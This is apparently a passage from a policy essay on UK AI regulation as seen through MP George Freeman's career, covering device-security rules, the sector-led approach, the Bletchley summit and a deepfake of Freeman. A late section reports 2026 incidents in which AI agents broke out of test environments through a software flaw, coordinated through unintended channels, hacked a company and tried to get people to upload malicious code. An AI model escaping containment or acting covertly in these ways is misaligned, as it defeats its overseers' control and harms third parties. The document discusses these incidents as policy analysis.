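On 11 September 2023, Freeman took regulations on the security of internet-connected devices through a Commons committee. They cover phones, smart speakers, baby monitors and other consumer products. The regulations show what he considered proportionate when he had to put something into law, although they are not AI rules. The debate appears in the same collection as a later statement on satellite navigation by Freeman (2023), *Position, Navigation and Timing Resilience*.

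The regulations impose three duties on manufacturers. They may not sell products with universal or easily guessed default passwords. They must publish a contact point for anyone who finds a security flaw. In 2022, fewer than a third of manufacturers worldwide had any policy on this. They must also state clearly the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. A manufacturer can show compliance by meeting certain international standards.

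Freeman exempted medical devices, smart meters and vehicle charge points because other rules covered them. He also exempted laptops, desktop computers and tablets without a mobile connection, arguing that they already had mature protection and that their manufacturers would face unusual difficulties. He declined to set a minimum period for updates until the effect of the first duties was known, so a manufacturer may support a product only briefly as long as it says so. In return he promised "an annual process" of asking MPs and industry whether the rules should go further, and pointed out that the parent Act let ministers add requirements. He left office two months later, so others would have to run that process.

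His former taskforce colleague Theresa Villiers asked whether the rules would stop a determined attack by a hostile state. Freeman said they would not, but that they gave customers a basic minimum. He answered Onwurah's accusation that the government had been slow by saying that the pandemic had intervened and that Britain was still ahead of the EU. He was right about the timing, since the British rules took effect in April 2024 and the EU's broader Cyber Resilience Act applies in full only from December 2027. But the EU will require manufacturers to supply updates, normally for at least five years, while Britain requires them only to publish the date until which they will do so.

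The regulations fit his idea of moving early, starting small and adding more later, but they fit "regulate the application" much less well. The password ban applies to a whole class of technology, from smart speakers to baby monitors, and leaves out products that a specialist regulator already covers. Freeman evidently had no objection to a binding rule across many sectors when the fault was common, the remedy was cheap and no existing regulator was going to impose it. Somebody could make a similar case for a few basic duties on AI developers, such as telling people when a program has assessed their job application.

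### What became of the sector-led approach

Donelan (2024) published the government's response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024, about three months after Freeman left government. She asked regulators to publish their approaches to AI by April and gave them £10 million to build expertise, out of a package of more than £100 million that went mostly to research. The UK government's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), guidance issued the same day, stated that the principles were voluntary and their use "ultimately at regulators' discretion". The government did not introduce the legal duty to have regard to them. But Donelan did set out early thinking on binding requirements for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which would regulate some AI before anyone had chosen a use for it.

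The regulators did quite a lot with what they had. The FCA, the MHRA, the ICO and the equality commission all published their approaches that spring, and the MHRA opened a sandbox for AI medical devices. The FCA later began live testing of AI with firms, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The ICO audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations. The audits are good evidence for Freeman's side, since an existing regulator found serious faults without an AI Act. But they were voluntary, and a less careful supplier could have declined.

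Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for the most powerful models. The bill was due late that year, but ministers delayed it, apparently to stay in line with the United States, and had still not published a draft by June 2026, according to the law firm RPC's *UK AI regulation* (2026). Labour kept the sector regulators but changed the emphasis of their work. *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, contrasts the white paper, which envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, with Labour's 2025 action plan, which encouraged them to promote innovation. By December 2025 Kendall had all but confirmed that there would be no general AI bill. In a speech the following month, much of which Freeman could have given, she praised Britain's "pragmatic approach on regulation" and promoted the AI Growth Lab, a sandbox for the whole economy.

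In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called the law "patchy and confused". Ministers had made nearly the same complaint in 2023, when they offered the white paper as the solution. The committee objected that developers could pass liability on to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to find faults. In the summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), the committee added that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. That is too sweeping for medical devices, but it describes the hiring program well. The committee wanted a single AI regulator and an AI Act that graded systems by risk, banned some uses and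 required prior approval for others. Much of this resembles the EU's law, although the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet had an approach fit for purpose.

Ministers became slightly more open to further regulation. Two days after the committee reported, a government spokesperson said it should not assume that the existing framework would "always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, ruled out "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" at Labour's conference in September. In October the government also tabled a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers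 over foreign AI firms* (2026). For everyday uses of AI, however, ministers continued to rely on the specialist regulators, whose role they stressed in their reply to the human rights committee on 20 November. Ten days later Andy Burnham told senior MPs that international principles should come before an AI bill, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for a bill.

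## Frontier AI risk, the Bletchley summit and the years since

At the end of May 2023, two months after the white paper came out, more than 350 researchers and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be given the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the statement, according to Durrani's *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science* (2023), and the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Freeman said such people were "right" to warn of the dangers but cautioned against a one-size-fits-all approach to regulation, Research Professional News reported.

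This short comment is the clearest known evidence of what Freeman thought about existential risk, but it doesn't show that he thought the danger was likely. He may only have believed that scientists were right to raise it. The signatories also had different dangers in mind. The astronomer Martin Rees, who signed, later explained that he was less worried about a superintelligent AI taking over.

Few of the people who feared extinction wanted one set of rules for all AI. They were mostly concerned with the handful of companies that train the largest models. Freeman's caution was a fair point against a general AI Act, but it did not address what he would do about the models that worried the signatories.

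### Models without a single use

Regulating applications is hardest with a general-purpose model, because it has no single application. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a recruitment agency all build products on the same model. The MHRA can deal with the hospital's diagnostic software and the FCA with the bank's lending. But if the fault is in the model itself, each regulator sees only its own part of the problem, and none can order the developer to fix it for everybody. If the model helps a private individual make a dangerous virus, there may be no regulated product or firm involved. The central team promised in the white paper might have noticed such a gap, but it would have had no power to fill it.

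The government could answer this objection by testing the most capable models centrally and legislating only when the tests reveal something that existing law cannot handle. Ministers would then know whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, and would not have to write rules for dangers that never appear.

Viscount Camrose was the minister who argued along these lines in public. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, he told PoliticsHome that policymakers should focus on "measurable, observable evidence" and produce "very, very targeted regulation" as problems arose. Freeman may well have agreed, but his known comments from that year cover only the regulation of applications.

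Waiting for evidence makes sense with a biased hiring program, since the first cases do limited damage and show what needs fixing, but it makes less sense when the first case could be a pandemic. Central testing also depends on developers giving testers access, which no British law required in 2023.

### The government's turn to frontier AI

Rishi Sunak's government began building a central testing body while it was still consulting on the white paper. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, later named the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in June Sunak announced an international summit. A government paper for the summit concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, although experts in the Government Office for Science thought such a threat "highly unlikely", according to City AM's *No10*.

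In a speech on 26 October, which the UK government published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, but he did not conclude that Britain needed a law. He said it was "hard to regulate something if you don't fully understand it", in remarks quoted in City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, and he defended the country's "principles-based, proportionate approach".

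The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to work together to understand the risks, but took on no binding obligations. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

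The Commons science committee had wanted a broader agenda. In an interim report that August, it listed twelve challenges in governing AI, including existential risk, bias, privacy, copyright and the effect on jobs, and it thought the summit should address them all. This was fairly close to Freeman's wish to keep attention on everyday uses. Still, a two-day meeting of governments was probably better suited to risks that cross borders than to British hiring software, and the narrower agenda produced a lasting institution.

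Freeman had no obvious part in this work. Sunak led it with Michelle Donelan and appointed two personal representatives to prepare the summit. One of them, Matt Clifford, answered MPs' questions about the summit the following week, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). It is not clear whether Freeman attended the summit or commented on it publicly at the time.

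Freeman resigned on 13 November, eleven days after the summit ended. The timing was a coincidence, because he had told the Conservative chief whip in September that he intended to go. His reasons did not concern AI policy. He cited his health, his family's well-being and life beyond the front bench, and later added that he could no longer afford his mortgage on a minister's salary.

### The false defection

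Freeman kept his seat at the July 2024 election, but his majority fell from 22,594 to 3,054. He joined the Commons science committee. In 2025 he wrote the Times article on AI and the creative industries, and that October he became a victim of AI himself.

A video appeared online in which Freeman seemed to announce that he was leaving the Conservatives for Reform UK, a rival party further to the right. He denied that he intended to join Reform and went to the police, as Bertah (2025) reported in *Deepfake video of Tory MP defecting to Reform referred to police*. He called the video an AI deepfake, meaning a realistic imitation of a real person. *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, also identified it as a probable lip-sync deepfake, in which AI alters someone's mouth to match invented words. The supposed defection was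 just about believable because another Conservative MP, Danny Kruger, had joined Reform the month before.

Thousands of constituents saw the video, according to *I was the victim of an AI deepfake*, an article Freeman wrote later that month. When he put out a denial, some people asked whether that was fake too. Meta, which owns Facebook, told him the video did not break its rules. He never learned whether a local prankster or a political opponent had made it.

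Freeman has since described himself as the first MP to suffer such an attack. That is doubtful, since fake audio of Keir Starmer circulated in October 2023 and fraudulent advertisements had used fake video of Sunak by early 2024. But his case exposed a weakness in the law. In a Commons speech on 2 March 2026, recorded in *Representation of the People Bill* (Freeman, 2026), he said that the police and prosecutors had encouraged him to bring a test case. He said he would have had to show psychological damage, and he was not prepared to tell the people of Mid Norfolk that he could not take a joke.

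The obstacle was probably the false communications offence in the Online Safety Act 2023. It covers people who send a message they know to be false, but only if they intend to cause somebody non-trivial psychological or physical harm. Someone who wants to mislead or amuse voters may not intend that. A government spokesperson told Luck, for *Democracy in the age of deepfakes*, that platforms must proactively tackle fraud by false representation. This barely addressed the problem, because that offence concerns money and property, and whoever invented Freeman's defection may have wanted neither.

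### What Freeman wanted changed

In October 2025, Freeman initially argued that Parliament would have to intervene if the platforms did not enforce proper standards. He compared the problem to impersonating a police officer, which the law punishes severely because the public has to be able to trust the uniform.

By December he was one of about six MPs discussing amendments to the government's planned elections bill, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections*. He also had doubts about relying on legislation, saying Parliament too often passed laws that "big tech can ignore", and wondered whether AI could identify deepfakes automatically and more quickly.

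In the March debate, Freeman supported amendments by Emily Darlington, a Labour member of the science committee, to counter political disinformation, but he also asked for a broader law to protect every citizen from having their identity stolen. That spring he called for Britain to do this by following Denmark, which was working on a law to give people copyright in their own body, face and voice.

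UK law has no general right of this kind. A celebrity can sometimes stop a company from faking an endorsement, but that helps people who earn money from their fame more than it helps a backbench MP or a teacher. CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) reported in June that a similar proposal in the United States, a federal bill to let people sue over unauthorised copies of their voice or likeness, had taken its biggest step forward yet.

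A right over one's likeness would have suited Freeman's case better than the criminal law did. He would not have had to prove what the maker intended or claim to be traumatised, and Meta would have had a legal reason to remove the video once he complained. He still would not have known who made it. Politicians could also use such a right against people who mock them. Freeman insisted that humour and satire were important to democracy and that his case was different, but he did not explain how the law should distinguish between them. One possible test is whether a reasonable viewer would be deceived. That would have covered the defection video but not the AI-generated clip in which a Conservative frontbencher, Robert Jenrick, showed the justice secretary dressed as a clown.

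Ministers have not given Freeman what he asked for. The promised consultation on digital replicas was late, and by 1 December ministers had rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians because there was no "reliable" way of telling what is real, as Mortimer (2026) reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*. The lack of a reliable test is a serious problem for his idea of automatic detection, but it matters less for the right he later proposed, because the person in the video usually knows whether it is genuine and can complain. A court might still have to decide what to do about a politician who claims a real recording is fake.

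The affair also shows how an obvious use of cheap AI technology can be left with no regulator responsible for it. Darlington told PoliticsHome that the Electoral Commission had no real remit online, while the Online Safety Act did not cover elections, so the communications regulator, Ofcom, had not made them a priority. The principle of regulating the application works here only if Parliament first makes somebody responsible for that application.

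Freeman's tone had changed since 2023, when he worried about "demonising a technology". In his 2026 PoliticsHome article *As the first MP to be deepfaked*, he told Parliament to choose between regulating AI lightly and setting "clear, values-based rules" to stop it from undermining democracy, society and the economy. He complained that the big platforms had shown the science committee little sense of responsibility, and that dependence on American and Chinese technology put British laws and values at risk. He presented this as consistent with the 2021 taskforce, arguing that a trusted regulator can lead new markets. That is partly true, since he always wanted some rules early, but the taskforce had mostly looked at the cost of regulation to companies, and he was now more concerned with the harm that unregulated companies do to others.

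### Agents that escaped their tests

Most of Freeman's known comments on AI since 2024 concern creators and deepfakes. Meanwhile, the government was dealing with issues closer to the warning he had called "right".

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She signed it as chair, so it is not evidence of Freeman's own opinion.

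Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about a series of such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In one case, agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of them had coordinated over several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Some had tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

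Narayan also gave reasons for calm. All the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as set, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting as if they were in one after they reached the real internet. He thought existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. They are therefore evidence of careless containment as well as dangerous abilities.

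They are still awkward for a policy of regulating uses, because nobody was yet using these systems for anything. There was no patient, borrower or job applicant, and so no obvious sector regulator. Narayan added that the affected organisations had all met their jurisdictions' cybersecurity standards. Even if a regulator had supervised the victims perfectly, the attacks might still have happened, because the people running the agents were responsible for the precautions that would have stopped them. The institute's part in the attacks also shows that central testing can be dangerous if the testers are not careful enough.

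Narayan mainly announced money, guidance and better defences. The money included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to respond to incidents involving agents. He promised to consider whether protections for autonomous systems needed strengthening, but proposed no new duty on frontier developers. Later that month, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), a written question and answer in the House of Lords, the government restated its policy of leaving "most AI systems" to existing regulators.

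Some parliamentarians wanted to go much further. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Andy Burnham to support it, and that the government declined. Camrose, who as a minister had wanted to wait for observable evidence, has moved too, though not necessarily as far. He supports ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so he evidently now thinks the time for rules has come. Freeman's position on such rules is unclear.

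### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the possibility of AI soon building better AI without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset".

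Burnham wanted the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for it. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. For now, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The clause on inspecting AI companies that ministers had tabled in October would give the government firmer powers, if Parliament passes it.

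The letter makes the policy of waiting for evidence harder to defend. The directors reported that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Camrose had treated the lack of evidence of harm as a reason to hold back, but the lack of evidence of safety matters more if developers have to show that their systems are safe before they build them. Freeman objected in 2021 to putting the burden of proof on innovators too readily, but in his 2026 article he wrote that "the burden must be on AI to show it can coexist" with the creative industries. He is not known to have applied the same standard to frontier models.
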